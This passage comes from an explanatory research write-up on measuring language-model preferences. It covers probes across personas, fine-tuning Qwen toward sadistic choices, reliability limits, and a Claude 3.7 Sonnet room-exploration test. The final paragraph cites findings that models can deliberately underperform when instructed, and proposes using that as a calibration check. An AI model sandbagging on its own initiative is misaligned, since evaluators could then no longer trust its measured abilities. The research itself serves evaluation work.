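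If all personas shared one underlying set of preferences, the assistant's would be the natural candidate. Gilg and colleagues tested this by training probes on one persona and applying them to another. The probes' predictions correlated more strongly with the utilities of the persona used for training (0.67 on average) than with the assistant's (0.38), so the study found no sign that every persona's preferences tend towards the assistant's. The assistant's own preferences were stable, as utilities measured with "You are a helpful assistant" in the prompt correlated at 0.975 with those measured without it.

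Training can change preferences in a way that a prompt doesn't. The researchers trained Qwen on examples of sadistic replies until it chose harmful tasks in 78% of pairs. The original probe's predictions then had a correlation of −0.10 with the new utilities, and the predictions of a probe trained on the sadistic version had a correlation of only 0.05 with the original's utilities. Some preference information carried over to milder characters that other researchers had trained into the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A measurement on the standard assistant may therefore still be informative about a prompted character, but the experimenter should measure again after further training.

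### When a mismatch means little

Disagreement between a preference and a behaviour can come from weak measurement. Psychologists describe the effect with a formula in which R is the reliability of each measure:

$$r_{observed} = r_{true}\sqrt{R_{preference} \cdot R_{behaviour}}$$

Hung's generalisability coefficient, a measure of reliability, is 0.35 with five instruments. If the behavioural test has a reliability of 0.50, even a perfect link between preference and behaviour would produce a correlation of only about 0.42. With a single use of one instrument, the maximum is 0.16, so a measured correlation of 0.1 would not show that the model ignores its preferences.

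This excuse doesn't apply equally to every study. Slama and colleagues' preference rankings were very consistent, and for four of the five models the link with BoolQ accuracy had the same sign in both sets of questions, so the effects on accuracy are probably real but small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's even spread across the four rooms is much harder to interpret. In four of its ten free sessions it read exactly two letters in each room, and it usually stopped exploring within seven minutes because it wrongly concluded that it had answered every letter. It may have no favourite topic, or it may have treated the building as a list of places to visit.

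An experimenter can check whether a behavioural test could detect a preference by giving the model one. In the room test, she could say in the system prompt that the model loves coding problems, then count how often it visits the coding room. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet still reads two letters in each room, its even spread without that prompt is no evidence about what it prefers. For the reading questions, she could tell the model to answer less carefully for one entity. Studies cited by Slama and colleagues found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, so its accuracy should drop. If it does, and the uninstructed model's accuracy varies by less than a point, she has good evidence that the preference barely affects how well the model works.
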